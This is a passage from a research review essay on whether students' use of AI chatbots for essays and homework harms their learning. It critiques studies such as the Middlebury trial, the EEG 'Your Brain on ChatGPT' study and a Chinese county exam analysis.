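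These errors are harder to catch than invented references. A chatbot might tell the student that petitions forced Parliament to act, and link to a real review of *Econocide* that says only that petitions may have mattered. If she opens the link and sees a respectable journal and the right book, she may think she has checked the claim. To find the error, she has to read the relevant page closely enough to notice the difference between "may have mattered" and "forced", and AI summaries let her skip that kind of reading.

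Students often turn to AI to avoid that work. Seven of the 15 students interviewed for *Uptake of Large Language Models by London Medical Students* had made ChatGPT part of how they work, particularly for research and preparing essays, and one liked spending "less time reading tons of papers to find an answer". So when AI tools cite real pages, much of the problem shifts from invented references to claims that the cited pages may not support. Teachers, too, can check whether a book exists more quickly than whether it says what a student claims.

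### Choosing a method and gathering data

Some assignments require students to gather their own evidence, for example by running a survey, interviewing people or counting something in an archive. Suppose the student wants to know who signed the petitions in one town. She has to decide whether to trace every name or every tenth name, and what to do with a man listed as a weaver in one record and a merchant in another. If she drops everyone she can't trace, she will probably drop more of the poor, who tend to appear in fewer records. Her answer could then be wrong even if she has found and read all the right books.

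AI tools can also do much of this work, including suggesting a research design, writing a questionnaire, sorting interview answers into categories and running the statistics. Yet there is hardly any evidence on what students fail to learn when they hand these jobs over. Stadler and colleagues describe their task as scientific inquiry, but their students only looked up other people's findings. Mittal and colleagues, Melumad and Yun, and Ma and colleagues didn't ask anyone to design a study either, let alone design one later without help.

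Studies of AI in research methods tend to look at what the AI can produce. In *Large language model-assisted research question development in public health*, for example, researchers gave GPT-4 a summary of about 4,249 public comments on an American nutrition programme to help develop research questions. The quality of those questions would be weak evidence of whether a student given them could think of her own.

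The gap matters because people also use their knowledge of research methods to judge what they read. A student who has decided whom to leave out of her own survey is probably more likely to spot a flaw like the uneven exclusions in Liu and colleagues' first fraction experiment. If she has always let AI make such decisions, she may not think to check how exclusions were made.

AI could also give her more practice. Sorting 2,000 signatures by occupation might take her several weeks by hand. A tool that does it in an afternoon would leave time to compare three towns, or to see how the result changes when she counts shopkeepers as merchants. She would learn from these comparisons if she set the categories herself and checked a sample of the names. If she accepts the categories the tool suggests, she may not know which numbers in her table depend on a guess.

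## Do students write and argue worse once the AI is gone?

Experiments so far give little sign that using AI for one essay makes students write worse on their own afterwards. At Middlebury College, students who had access to AI for an assignment wrote slightly better unaided essays a week later than students who did not, though the difference could be due to chance. In separate experiments, adults who practised on job application letters with an AI tool later wrote better letters without it. But the people in these experiments used AI for less than an hour, and only a handful of the Middlebury students had it do all their writing.

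The best-known study of whether AI weakens students' writing did not run the test needed to find out. Researchers have to take the AI away, ask everyone to write, and compare the students who had been using it with people who worked without it from the start.

### Brain recordings and a quoting test

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third had no tools. Each person stayed in the same group for three sessions. Eighteen came back for a fourth, in which those from the ChatGPT group wrote without tools and those from the no-tools group used ChatGPT. The four sessions took place over four months.

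The researchers used electroencephalography (EEG) to measure electrical activity in the brain through electrodes on the scalp. They report that activity in different parts of the brain was most closely linked in people without tools, less so in people with a search engine, and least in people with ChatGPT. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them minutes after finishing. In the fourth session, people who had used ChatGPT now wrote without tools, but still showed weaker links in two frequency bands, alpha and beta. Kosmyna and colleagues call this "cognitive debt" and conclude that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels".

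The generation effect predicts the quoting result, since people who paste in a paragraph haven't produced it themselves. But Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a commentary on the paper, doubt that reciting a sentence is a good test of learning. Kosmyna and colleagues also asked people about the argument of their essays, which would have been a better test, but did not report the answers. Search engine users quoted their essays about as well as people without tools. This is evidence against the idea that people lose more the more help they get, and suggests that the loss comes from having the text written for them.

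The brain recordings are harder to interpret. Kosmyna and colleagues counted "significant connections", meaning pairs of electrodes whose signals were more closely linked in one group than in another. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, the link is stronger in the no-tools group for 12, stronger in the ChatGPT group for 3, and about the same in both for 85. The no-tools group would then have four times as many significant connections, even though the groups were similar on most pairs. Stanković and colleagues point out that a lower count therefore doesn't mean weaker brain activity overall. They also note that in the beta band the count was higher for ChatGPT users than for people without tools.

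Some of these connections may be due to chance. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes without explaining how they chose them. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise would produce about 50 significant results. The researchers say they corrected for multiple comparisons, but they don't say how strictly.

Even a clear difference in EEG readings would not show that students had lost an ability. Reading ChatGPT's paragraph is a different task from composing one, so we should expect the readings to differ. Weaker links between brain regions can also reflect a shift of attention, a change of strategy or low motivation.

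The study was also small. Stanković and colleagues calculate that it needed about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between the groups. Even for the more usual 80% chance, it would have needed about 100 by the same formula. Some results for particular essay topics come from only two to four essays per group.

The fourth session matters most to the idea of a debt, but the paper reports its results inconsistently. In the results section, people who switched from ChatGPT to writing alone quoted their essays more accurately than people who switched to ChatGPT. The discussion gives the opposite result, and the abstract also attributes better recall to the people who switched to ChatGPT. If the results section is right, people who had relied on ChatGPT for three sessions could quote their work again once they wrote it themselves.

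People in that session also wrote on topics they had already covered, and familiarity alone might reduce brain activity. The researchers could not check this because no group repeated a topic with the same tool as before.

Above all, the study never compared the unaided writing of ChatGPT users with that of people who had not used it in the experiment. When the ChatGPT users finally wrote without it in the fourth session, the no-tools group was using ChatGPT. Had everyone written without tools in that session, the study would have provided at least a small test of whether ChatGPT users had become worse writers.

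Kosmyna and Hauptmann are more cautious on the project's web page, also titled *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, where they call the study preliminary and refer only to "potential changes in learning skills". They note that they recruited people from a few neighbouring institutions and did not separately examine stages of writing such as finding ideas and drafting. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports that other scientists also warned against reading too much into such a small experiment.

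### A week later at Middlebury

Contractor and Reyes came much closer to testing this properly. They gave each of 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study and write about blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR. One essay question asked which of three barriers to carbon capture was most critical, and how it affected the other two. Students then took a short test without help.

About a week later, the students took a longer test and had 20 minutes to write a second essay on the same topic, answering a different question. They could not use AI or notes. The researchers had not told them to expect more tests, and only 5% had looked anything up in the meantime.

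Three or four people with a master's degree or a doctorate graded each essay without knowing whether its writer had been given access to AI. An AI model also graded the essays, and Contractor and Reyes averaged the human and AI scores.

| | Average without AI access | Gain with AI access | Gain in SD (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test straight after studying | 56.3% | 7.2 percentage points | 0.28 (0.04 to 0.53) |
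| Essay written while AI was available | 5.5 out of 10 | 0.45 points | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.63) |
| Test a week later | 50.0% | 3.9 percentage points | 0.21 (−0.01 to 0.44) |
| Unaided essay a week later | 4.5 out of 10 | 0.33 points | 0.24 (−0.03 to 0.51) |

Both later gains fall just short of the usual 5% significance level. If AI access made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time on the test and 8% of the time on the essay. The confidence intervals run from almost no effect to a gain of about half a standard deviation, so the experiment is better evidence that AI access did no harm on average than that it helped.

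Contractor and Reyes made their plan for the trial public four days before its start date. They had named overall essay quality as one of their main outcomes in advance, so they could not simply pick whichever measure gave the best result.

Students who had not had access to AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the later test by about 25 percentage points. Those who had had access guessed that it raised theirs by 3 points, close to the actual gain of 3.9.

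The essays can't show whether students became better at arguing in general. The second essay was on the same topic as the first, so students who had learned more about carbon capture had more to say, even if they argued no better. The scores for particular qualities fit this explanation. Use of evidence and examples improved most (0.35 SD), and organization improved least (0.15 SD, which could easily be chance). To test writing skill separately from knowledge, the researchers would have needed an essay on a new topic.

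The students with access to AI did most of their own writing. AI-detection software classified about 29% of the text in their first essays as AI-generated, compared with 7% in the group without access. The experiment therefore mainly compared students who wrote their whole first essay with students who wrote, on average, about 70% of theirs.

On the first test, about 1% of students without AI access and 11% of those with it admitted to using forbidden help, and proctors also caught more students in the AI group. The gain on that test fell from 0.28 to 0.15 SD when Contractor and Reyes left out the students who admitted it, but only to 0.24 SD when they instead left out those whom proctors had caught. They found no violations in the second session, so cheating there can't explain the later gains.

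The fixed session is a bigger problem for applying the result to homework, because students couldn't save time by delegating work to the AI. Those who finished early had to wait until 50 minutes after the start.

The 35-minute limit may also have favoured the students who used AI. Students without AI spent more than half their time writing, which left only about 15 minutes to read and search. The student with three weeks for her 1807 paper has time to read Drescher and write her own draft, so she has less to gain from a tool that saves drafting time.

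### The seven students who handed over the work

The average result is weak evidence about the effects of delegation, because very few students delegated. Of the 107 students with access to AI, 75 used the ChatGPT account. A research assistant read their conversations and judged that seven of these students (9%) had used AI only to do the work for them.

Contractor and Reyes compared each type of user with the students without access to AI. The differences below are in standard deviations.

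| How students used AI | Number of students | Essay with AI available | Unaided essay a week later | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI did the work | 7 | +1.50 | −0.14 | −0.24 |
| AI explained or commented | 46 | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.24 |
| Both | 20 | +0.89 | +0.25 | +0.28 |

The students who had AI do the work handed in by far the best essays, but a week later, without it, they wrote slightly worse ones than students who had never had access. Their scores fell by 1.64 SD between the two essays. Because the first score largely reflected ChatGPT's writing, scores would usually drop even if the students' own writing hadn't changed, so the fall doesn't measure lost skill.

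The loss of 0.14 SD is a fairer measure, but it is extremely uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.0 to +0.7 SD, so these seven students might have been much worse or much better off than the others. They also weren't a random sample. Before the session, they had answered 43% of the questions on their topic correctly, compared with 31% among students without access, though that is a lead of only about four correct answers across all seven students.

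The results for the 20 students who both delegated work to AI and asked it for explanations make the case against delegation less clear. Software classified 57% of the text in their first essays as AI-generated, yet a week later they did about as well as students who had used AI only for explanations. On both the unaided essay and the later test, all students who had AI do at least some of the work scored roughly 0.14 SD above students without access. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no evidence that having AI write part of one essay is harmful. Asking for explanations as well may have made up for some of the lost writing practice.

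### How the results changed between versions

Contractor and Reyes had published an earlier version in July 2026, and several figures changed by October.

| | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on essay with AI available | +0.17 SD | +0.34 SD |
| Effect on unaided essay a week later | +0.20 SD | +0.24 SD |
| Effect on test a week later | +0.27 SD | +0.21 SD |
| Share of AI users classed as delegating | 32% | 9% |
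| Delegators' essay with AI available | +0.54 SD | +1.50 SD |
| Delegators' unaided essay a week later | +0.02 SD | −0.14 SD |
| Delegators' test a week later | +0.19 SD | −0.24 SD |

In July, the estimated effect of AI on essays written while students could use it was small and too imprecise to rule out chance. By October, the estimate had doubled and was statistically significant. The gain on the later test was statistically significant in July but fell just short of significance in October.

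The figures for delegators changed most because a different set of students counted as delegating. In July, an AI model classified roughly 23 students as delegators based on their conversations. In October, the researchers relied on a person's classification, which had seven. They also had an AI model classify the conversations again as a check, and it counted 18. Human and AI classifications evidently differ on when help becomes delegation, and with groups this small, moving a few students between categories can turn a gain into a loss.

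The qualities that seemed to improve in the unaided essays also changed. In July, they were style and relevance to the question, while the gain in the use of evidence could have been chance. In October, style and the use of evidence improved reliably, but relevance did not. The experiment therefore doesn't give teachers good reason to conclude that AI helps students use evidence in particular.

In both versions, students with access to AI wrote somewhat better unaided essays on average, but those who had delegated to it kept none of their earlier advantage.

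### Learning from a good example

In *Coach not crutch* (2025, revised February 2026), Lira, Rogers and colleagues tested a kind of practice in which AI did nearly all the writing. Across three experiments, a total of 7,238 adults learned five rules for professional writing, such as "less is more" and making it easy to respond, and then worked on badly written cover letters.

In one experiment, 2,238 people practised with an AI tool, practised alone or did not practise. The tool instantly rewrote a letter to follow the five rules, and people could edit the result. Everyone then had seven minutes to improve a new letter without AI, on a page that blocked copying and pasting.

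People who had practised with the tool wrote letters 0.38 SD better than those of people who had practised alone. They had spent slightly less time practising (3.7 minutes against 4.2) and typed about a quarter as much. A day later, they were 0.41 SD ahead. Of 150 other people who saw a description of the experiment, nearly two-thirds predicted that practising alone would teach more.

Another experiment, with 2,003 people, suggests why the tool helped. One group was shown a letter that AI had rewritten but couldn't edit it. The letters they later wrote themselves were 0.37 SD better than those of people who had practised alone, and about as good as those of people who had used the tool. The benefit therefore seems to have come from seeing a good example. A teacher could also supply one, but AI can take the letter a learner is working on and improve it in seconds.

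In the remaining experiment, 2,997 people rewrote a letter alone and revised it the next day with help. Those who had used AI later wrote better letters unaided than those who had searched Google for tips and examples (by 0.46 SD) or received comments and a rewritten letter from a professional editor (by 0.20 SD).

These experiments are good evidence that people can sometimes do less work and learn more. They had thousands of participants, so the gains are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the scoring favoured the people who used AI. An AI model scored each letter on the same five rules that the tool had followed, so people who had used the tool had already seen something close to an ideal answer for the test.

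Lira and colleagues also asked other people which of two letters would make them more likely to interview the applicant. The benefit of practising with AI was smaller on this measure. In the first experiment, letters from people who had practised with AI were chosen 54% of the time, compared with 50% for people who had practised alone. In the comparison with professional editors, the two groups' letters did equally well.

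A day later, people who had practised alone were only 0.05 SD ahead of people who had not practised at all, a gap that could easily be chance. AI practice therefore beat a few minutes of work that had taught people almost nothing, which is a much easier standard than a term of essays with a teacher's comments.

### Could an example teach students to argue from sources?

Cover letters are well suited to learning from examples. Someone who compares a rambling letter with its improved version can see almost every change that matters, such as a long sentence turned into a short list, and can then make the same kinds of changes to the next letter.

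Suppose the student with the 1807 paper asks AI for a paragraph on whether economic decline caused abolition. A good paragraph might state Williams's case, concede its strongest point and then give Drescher's evidence against it. She could learn from it how to present an opposing view fairly and where to put a concession.

But the paragraph would not show her how to decide between the two historians. In Bereiter and Scardamalia's terms, she would see the result of knowledge transforming but none of the steps, such as testing a claim against the evidence and giving it up when it fails.

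Lira and colleagues similarly note that a single example may teach less in mathematics or programming, because the final answer often doesn't show how someone reached it. An essay based on sources probably falls in between, because a reader can see its style and structure but not most of the judgement behind it. The patent experiment, in which only the senior lawyers learned from AI drafts, fits this view.

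A student could ask AI to show those steps as well, for example by setting out the evidence for three possible claims and explaining why it rejected two. That might teach more than a finished paragraph. Lira and colleagues did not test anything like this, and the Middlebury essays could not show whether it works, because students wrote about the same topic twice.

The findings also may not apply to repeated use, because participants used the tool once and then had to write for themselves. After several AI paragraphs, a student may see little that is new to her, but she still misses practice with every essay she has the AI write. Lira and colleagues say they don't know when repeated use would start to help less or do harm.

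More than nine in ten participants also said they were at least somewhat motivated to improve their writing. A student rushing to finish an assignment may instead paste in an AI-written paragraph without looking at how it works.

### What a trial with 50 students can miss

Researchers at Komazawa University in Tokyo ran two randomised experiments and waited longer than the others before testing students. They posted the trial, *Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning*, on the Open Science Framework, a site where researchers share their plans and data.

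In December 2023, 50 undergraduates did an essay-writing activity, and a randomly chosen half could use Bard, Google's forerunner to Gemini. Two weeks later, everyone wrote about the topic without AI. The Bard group averaged 6.50 points and the other group 6.23. The researchers conclude that AI does not impede learning in essay writing.

The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 1.6 points with AI to a loss of 1.1. Judging by the interval's width, a loss of 1.1 points would be nearly half a standard deviation, which is more than the 0.2 to 0.3 SD that students usually gain from extra writing in a school unit.

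If using AI lowered students' scores by 0.25 SD, an experiment that split 50 students at random into two groups would detect the loss only about one time in seven, because the groups' averages often differ by that much through luck alone. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 500 students. Even the Middlebury comparison of unaided essays would detect such a loss somewhat less than half the time.

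The second experiment found a large loss. In July 2024, 65 students practised creating references, which have to follow strict rules, and some of them could use Gemini. Two weeks later, without AI, the Gemini group averaged 5.98 points and the other group 7.54. The difference is 1.3 SD, which is large enough to show up clearly even in a small trial. A typical student from the Gemini group did worse than about nine in ten of the others.

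The researchers suggest that strict rules made the work more of a burden, so students were more inclined to leave it to AI. That is plausible, because a student can have a chatbot write a whole reference without learning where the year goes, while a student using one for an essay may still have to think about the topic. References are also easier to mark consistently than essays, so a loss of skill is easier to detect. The two experiments also differed in their students, dates and AI tools, so the type of task may not be the whole explanation.

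Most teachers care far more about choosing a claim or weighing one historian against another than about formatting references. In a comparable test of those skills, students would read new, conflicting sources and defend a position without help, two weeks or more after they last used AI.

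## What happens over months and years?

In the largest long-run study so far, Chinese secondary school pupils who started using AI got higher marks on homework but much lower marks on exams, and the drop in exam marks grew for about six months. The drop is so large that it is hard to take at face value, but records from an American maths platform show a similar pattern. No study found so far has tracked how well students write essays without AI after a year or more of using it.

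### Why losses may take time to appear

Most of the essay experiments let people use AI once and tested them within two weeks. If the loss from each use is small but adds up, such experiments will miss it. Suppose that having AI write one paper lowers a student's writing skill by 0.05 SD, a made-up figure. An experiment would need about 12,500 students to detect so small a loss four times out of five. But after 20 papers, the student could be 1 SD behind, which would move her from the 50th percentile to about the 16th.

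The learning a student loses by using AI to write papers might not add up, because she could catch up whenever she writes one herself. The losses could also grow faster than the number of papers, since later work builds on earlier work. A student who never learned to weigh Williams against Drescher will get less from a second-year seminar that depends on that skill.

Students also need time to learn how to delegate work to a chatbot. In experiments, the chatbot is usually open beside the task, but at home students have to find a tool and work out what to paste into it.

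### Comparing pupils who start at different times

Researchers can't easily keep AI from half a school for two years, so they study students who chose when to start using it. One method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in these students' scores with the change in other students' scores over the same period. Here is an invented example.

| | Average exam score in December | Average exam score in June | Change |
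|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils who started using AI in January | 70 | 62 | −8 |
| Pupils who never used AI | 72 | 74 | +2 |

The estimated effect of AI is −8 − 2 = −10 points. The June scores alone would give −12, but the AI users were already two points behind in December. The AI users' own change alone would give −8, which leaves out the two points they would probably have gained without AI.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI the users' scores would have changed by as much as everyone else's. Suppose the January starters turned to AI because they were losing interest in school, and their scores would have dropped to 65 anyway. AI would then have lowered their scores by only 3 points, but the method would still estimate a drop of 10.

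Researchers can check whether the two groups' scores moved together before anyone started using AI. If they did, the assumption is more believable but still unproven, because a pupil's troubles may begin in the same month as the AI use.

### Homework and exams in one Chinese county

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, applied this method to 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of the secondary pupils in a county in central China. The local education bureau supplied homework records and 30 months of exam marks from between September 2022 and June 2025. In June 2025 it also asked pupils when they had first used generative AI. About 80% had started by then, mostly with off-the-shelf chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

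The researchers grouped pupils by the month they started and measured how each group's scores had changed since the month before that. They subtracted the change among pupils who never started, then averaged the results across all the starting months.

| Outcome | When measured | Estimated effect of starting to use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Homework scores | 6–10 months after starting | +18% |
| Time per homework assignment | 6–10 months after starting | From 64 to about 45 minutes |
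| Monthly closed-book exams | 6–10 months after starting | −20% (1.4 SD) |
| High school entrance exam | At least two years after starting | −24% (1.5 SD) |
| College entrance exam | At least two years after starting | −18% (1.3 SD) |

The percentages are relative to the average score of pupils not using AI. The loss on monthly exams was small in the first month and grew until it levelled off after about six months. It averaged 13% over all the months since pupils started using AI.

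The 24% and 18% falls in entrance exam scores apply only to pupils who had started using AI at least two years earlier. Across all AI users who took these exams, scores were about 5 to 7% lower. Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, incorrectly presents the larger figures as falls in overall student performance. Strömberg and colleagues think the loss builds slowly because entrance exams cover several years of work, and pupils who started recently had learned much of it before they used AI. The two-year estimates are probably based on few pupils, since AI use in the county stayed low throughout 2023.

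### Pupils who finished too quickly

Strömberg and colleagues counted a pupil as outsourcing homework if it took less than 50 minutes per assignment, which was faster than any pupil without AI. Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81% met that definition, and half finished in under 45 minutes, which the researchers call full outsourcing. Pupils who finished quickly got very high homework marks and very low exam marks.

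Nobody saw what these pupils typed, so a pupil who worked faster because AI had explained the topic well would also count as outsourcing. Such a pupil should have done well in the exam, but among AI users with above-average homework marks, higher homework marks tended to go with lower exam marks. Teachers who relied on homework to identify who needed help would therefore have overlooked many of the pupils who had learned least.

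AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time. In an earlier version of his essay, *the 50 percent problem*, Riley says that a writer at *The Economist* and a Google researcher took this as a sign that AI does no harm, or even helps, if pupils keep studying. Riley objects that such a comparison leaves out the main harm, because the pupils studied less after they started using AI. He is right that it can't show the total effect of AI, but it does suggest that pupils lost marks mainly by doing less of the work.

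Even the slower AI users may have lost a little. Non-users took 64 minutes per assignment on average, and those who took longer tended to do better in exams. An AI user who spends 55 minutes and does as well in exams as a non-user who spends the same time is therefore matching one of the weaker non-users. Strömberg told Riley that only four of the pupils who had used AI for more than five months spent more than 65 minutes per assignment.

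Lost homework time alone seems too small to explain the 20% fall in exam scores. Pupils lost between 2.2 and 2.8 hours a week, or 5 to 6% of their total study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework is unusually valuable because it makes pupils recall and apply what they have learned. They also think pupils who outsourced weekend homework probably outsourced other schoolwork, and may have got less out of lessons because they had skipped the practice. The data can't confirm either suggestion.

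The losses varied with how much pupils used AI and with who they were:

- Pupils who used AI for an hour a week or less lost 5% on monthly exams, and those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%.
- The third of pupils with the highest marks in September 2022 lost 24%, compared with 16% for the lowest third.
- Pupils in grades 7 to 9 lost 24%, and those in grades 10 to 12 lost 17%. Teachers said the older pupils had more supervised work and stricter limits on AI.

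The weakest pupils lost least, so the usual worry that AI mainly harms those who are already struggling finds no support here.

### Large losses in politics, small ones in Chinese

The effect on monthly exams also differed by subject. The last column below shows each loss divided by the spread of marks in that subject, calculated from the averages and standard deviations in the paper.

| Subject | Fall in exam score | Fall in SD |
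|---|---|---|
| Social sciences (history, politics, geography) | 27% | About 0.9 |
| Mathematics | 22% | 0.84 |
| English | 17% | About 0.7 |
| Chinese | 9% | About 0.4 |

Chinese is the subject in which these pupils do most of their extended writing, so the small loss might suggest that writing skills hold up better than knowledge of facts. The loss may also be small because pupils use Chinese all day, whereas few would study politics without homework. A loss of 0.4 SD is still larger than the usual gain from adding writing to a school unit.

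But a Chinese exam tests reading and knowledge of the language as well as composition, and Strömberg and colleagues report only one mark for the whole subject. Essay marks could have fallen a lot while the other marks held steady, or they may not have fallen at all. The entrance exams could help settle this. Two graders score each written answer separately, so the authorities may still have separate essay marks.

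History is closer to the 1807 paper, and it must have fallen by somewhat less than 27%, since politics and geography fell most. These exams follow a national curriculum and mostly test what pupils have recently learned in class, so the results are much better evidence about subject knowledge than about research or argument.

Outsourcing alone also doesn't easily explain the pattern across subjects. Only 30 to 40% of pupils said they used AI for subjects other than mathematics and English, so at most about half of AI users can have used it for politics or geography. Yet AI users lost an average of 27% in the social sciences. If only those who used AI there had lost marks, their average loss would have been more than 50%. Either many pupils didn't report what they used AI for, or something wider was happening, such as pupils putting less effort into school in general.

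### Is the loss too large to believe?

A fall of 1.4 SD would take an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 8th. Gabriel Demombynes, in the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, calls this extraordinarily large for education research. He compares it with the gain of 0.31 SD in a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria.

Strömberg and colleagues reply that the effect looks large partly because of how it is measured. Each pupil's monthly score is an average over seven to nine subjects. Good and bad results partly cancel out, so pupils' averages are closer together than their marks in any one subject, and the same fall in marks equals more standard deviations. Measured against the spread within single subjects, the effect is about half as large. They also cite a Turkish experiment in which access to a chatbot that gave answers lowered maths exam scores by 17%, though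 percentages from different exams are only loosely comparable.

A loss of 0.84 SD in mathematics is still very large. The 1.4 SD figure may understate how unusual the change was, because scores were more spread out by the end of the study. Measured against the spread in September 2022, a 20% fall would be nearly 2 SD.

Some of the fall could have other causes. Demombynes gives the example of a child whose parents leave to work in another province, and who then both starts using AI and does worse at school. Strömberg and colleagues answer that such events can't explain a fall this large, because only five pupils who weren't using AI dropped by more than 20% over six months. Demombynes says smaller troubles could still explain part of the fall, but he expects that part to be minor.

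The non-users may also differ from the users in ways that affect the comparison. By June 2025 only one in five pupils had still not taken up AI, perhaps because their parents were strict or they especially liked studying. The two groups were much alike in family income, earlier marks and the other characteristics in the school records, and their exam averages differed by only about 0.2% in the months before the users started. But the records don't show how closely parents supervised homework, and that supervision could matter more once every pupil could easily use a chatbot.

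To test this, the researchers repeated the analysis with a wider comparison group that included pupils who would start using AI later. The estimates matched the originals to two decimal places for exam scores, homework scores and homework time. Adding so many pupils should have changed the numbers at least slightly, so the software may have used the same comparison group both times, in which case this check adds no evidence.

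The dates on which pupils started using AI are the weakest part of the data. Pupils reported them in June 2025, in some cases almost three years after starting. Teachers told them to look up when they had registered for each tool, but nobody knows how many did. Strömberg and colleagues argue that if the reported dates were too late, exam scores would have started falling before them, which did not happen. If the dates were too early, the loss would only seem to develop more slowly than it did.

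That argument doesn't explain the results for the earliest starters. One group in the study reported first using generative AI in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Doubao, one of the most popular tools in the county, did not appear until August 2023. Yet the estimated loss for early starters was already about 25% in early 2023, when the tools that most pupils later used did not yet exist. Some pupils may have given the date they registered for an app that added AI later, but if so, it is unclear what lowered their exam marks.

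The estimated loss after five months of AI use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025. It also shrank among the October 2022 group, so the change isn't only due to different pupils taking up AI. Strömberg and colleagues think pupils or teachers may have adapted. But if the early dates are unreliable, so is the 25% estimate, and the improvement may not be real.

The total loss can grow as more pupils use AI, even if each user now loses less. The researchers estimate that AI lowered the county's average exam score by 3.4% over the first two school years and by 9.9% by June 2025.

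The study is good evidence that routinely outsourcing homework harms learning, but much weaker evidence that the loss is 20%. The whole effect is unlikely to be an error, because heavier use was linked to larger losses and the results were similar on exams that teachers did not write.

### The same pattern in maths software

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compares types of maths problem instead of types of student, to avoid bias from who chooses to use AI. It uses ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform owned by McGraw Hill, where most of the researchers work. Students can copy a word problem into a chatbot and get the answer in seconds. For a graph problem, they have to read a plot and move points around on the screen, which is harder to hand over to a chatbot.

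Over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, and did not change measurably in grade 5, where children have less freedom to use AI. If AI had no effect, the time students spent on the two types of problem should have kept changing in step.

To check whether students had just become quicker at word problems, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at placement tests, which colleges use to decide which maths course a new student can take. Students' time on word problems fell by 12% relative to graph problems when they took the test unsupervised, but didn't fall when they were supervised.

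The placement tests also included some randomly assigned questions on material students should already have known. Under supervision, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students would otherwise have answered correctly, about 53% did. In unsupervised tests, where students could use AI, the odds rose by 85%, which would take the same 60% to about 74%. Students thus appeared to know less when they couldn't use AI, even though their unsupervised results improved.

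The supervised result is based on 6,698 answers and is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. The records also don't show which students used AI, so the researchers can't check whether those who did were the ones who forgot. But Strömberg's study has different weaknesses, and unrelated errors are unlikely to have produced such similar patterns in both studies.

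André Barcaui's randomised experiment, *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch* (2025), tested students after a longer delay than the essay experiments did. He assigned 120 undergraduates to study with or without ChatGPT and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had used ChatGPT answered 57.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 68.5% for the others. This suggests that a loss can last for six weeks after one period of study, but the experiment did not test whether losses accumulate over many such periods.

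### What university grades show

Three research teams have used university grades from before and after ChatGPT's release to compare courses that AI could affect more with courses it could affect less.

*Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity* (Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, 2026) reports that at an Israeli university, grades rose by about 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 in courses that relied mainly on take-home work, compared with courses that relied on exams. *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) examines more than 500,000 grades at a university in Texas. The share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points in courses with more writing and coding, and it rose more where homework counted for more of the grade. If students had simply learned more, grades should have risen in courses with exams too.

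Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, found no clear rise in grades at a large public university in the American Midwest. They compared courses where more of the grade came from unsupervised work with courses where less of it did. The pandemic complicated the comparison, because many courses had moved away from supervised exams and were only partly back to normal when ChatGPT appeared. AI had no detectable effect on grades if the pandemic's effects had ended by 2023, and raised grades slightly if those effects had persisted in full. Either way, the researchers could rule out a rise of more than 0.11 points on a 4-point scale.

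They also argue that the three studies differ less in the size of the effect than in its interpretation. In Texas, the average grade rose 0.12 points more in a course made up entirely of writing and coding tasks than in one with none. The rise in Israel is no longer statistically significant in the strictest comparisons, which include only courses that kept the same form of assessment.

Grades for take-home work measure performance, so a rise in grades can't show whether students learned more or less. Stable grades can't show this either. A teacher who marks students against one another would give out the same grades as before even if every student wrote slightly worse than students did five years ago.

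Exam marks would be better evidence, but there are few long comparisons. UMass Amherst reports a semester-long study of an economics course in which one section of 29 students could use AI with guidance and another section of 28 could not. The two sections' exam scores did not differ measurably. Christian Rojas, who led the study, cautions in *Does AI Change How Students Learn?* that the AI section scored slightly higher on every measure and that the study may have been too small to detect a real gain. Students with guidance may also use AI quite differently from pupils doing homework alone.

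### The missing essays

To find out whether students now write and argue worse, researchers would need essays that students wrote under supervision before and after 2022. Many universities have such essays in archived exam scripts. Examiners could mark a mixture of old and new scripts, typed up to hide the year. They would need to score the use of evidence and the handling of objections separately from knowledge of the subject.

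That would show whether standards had changed, but not whether AI was the cause. Students who took exams in 2024 had also missed months of school during the pandemic, and many had done less writing by hand. To separate these causes, researchers could compare courses at the same university that banned, allowed or taught the use of AI. They could also follow students from their first year to their last and record how they wrote each paper. Each student's first supervised essay would then provide the "before" score that the grade studies lack.

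## Why do some studies find gains, and what avoids the loss?

Studies of AI and learning get different results largely because they test different things. Some give students a general chatbot, while others use a tutor that withholds answers. Some fix the study time, while others let students stop when the work is done. In the best-known trial, a chatbot that gave only hints avoided nearly all the harm caused by an ordinary chatbot, but pupils who used the hint-only version learned no more than pupils with a textbook. For essays and research papers, teachers have many proposals for avoiding the loss but very little evidence about which ones work.

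### What the reviews add together

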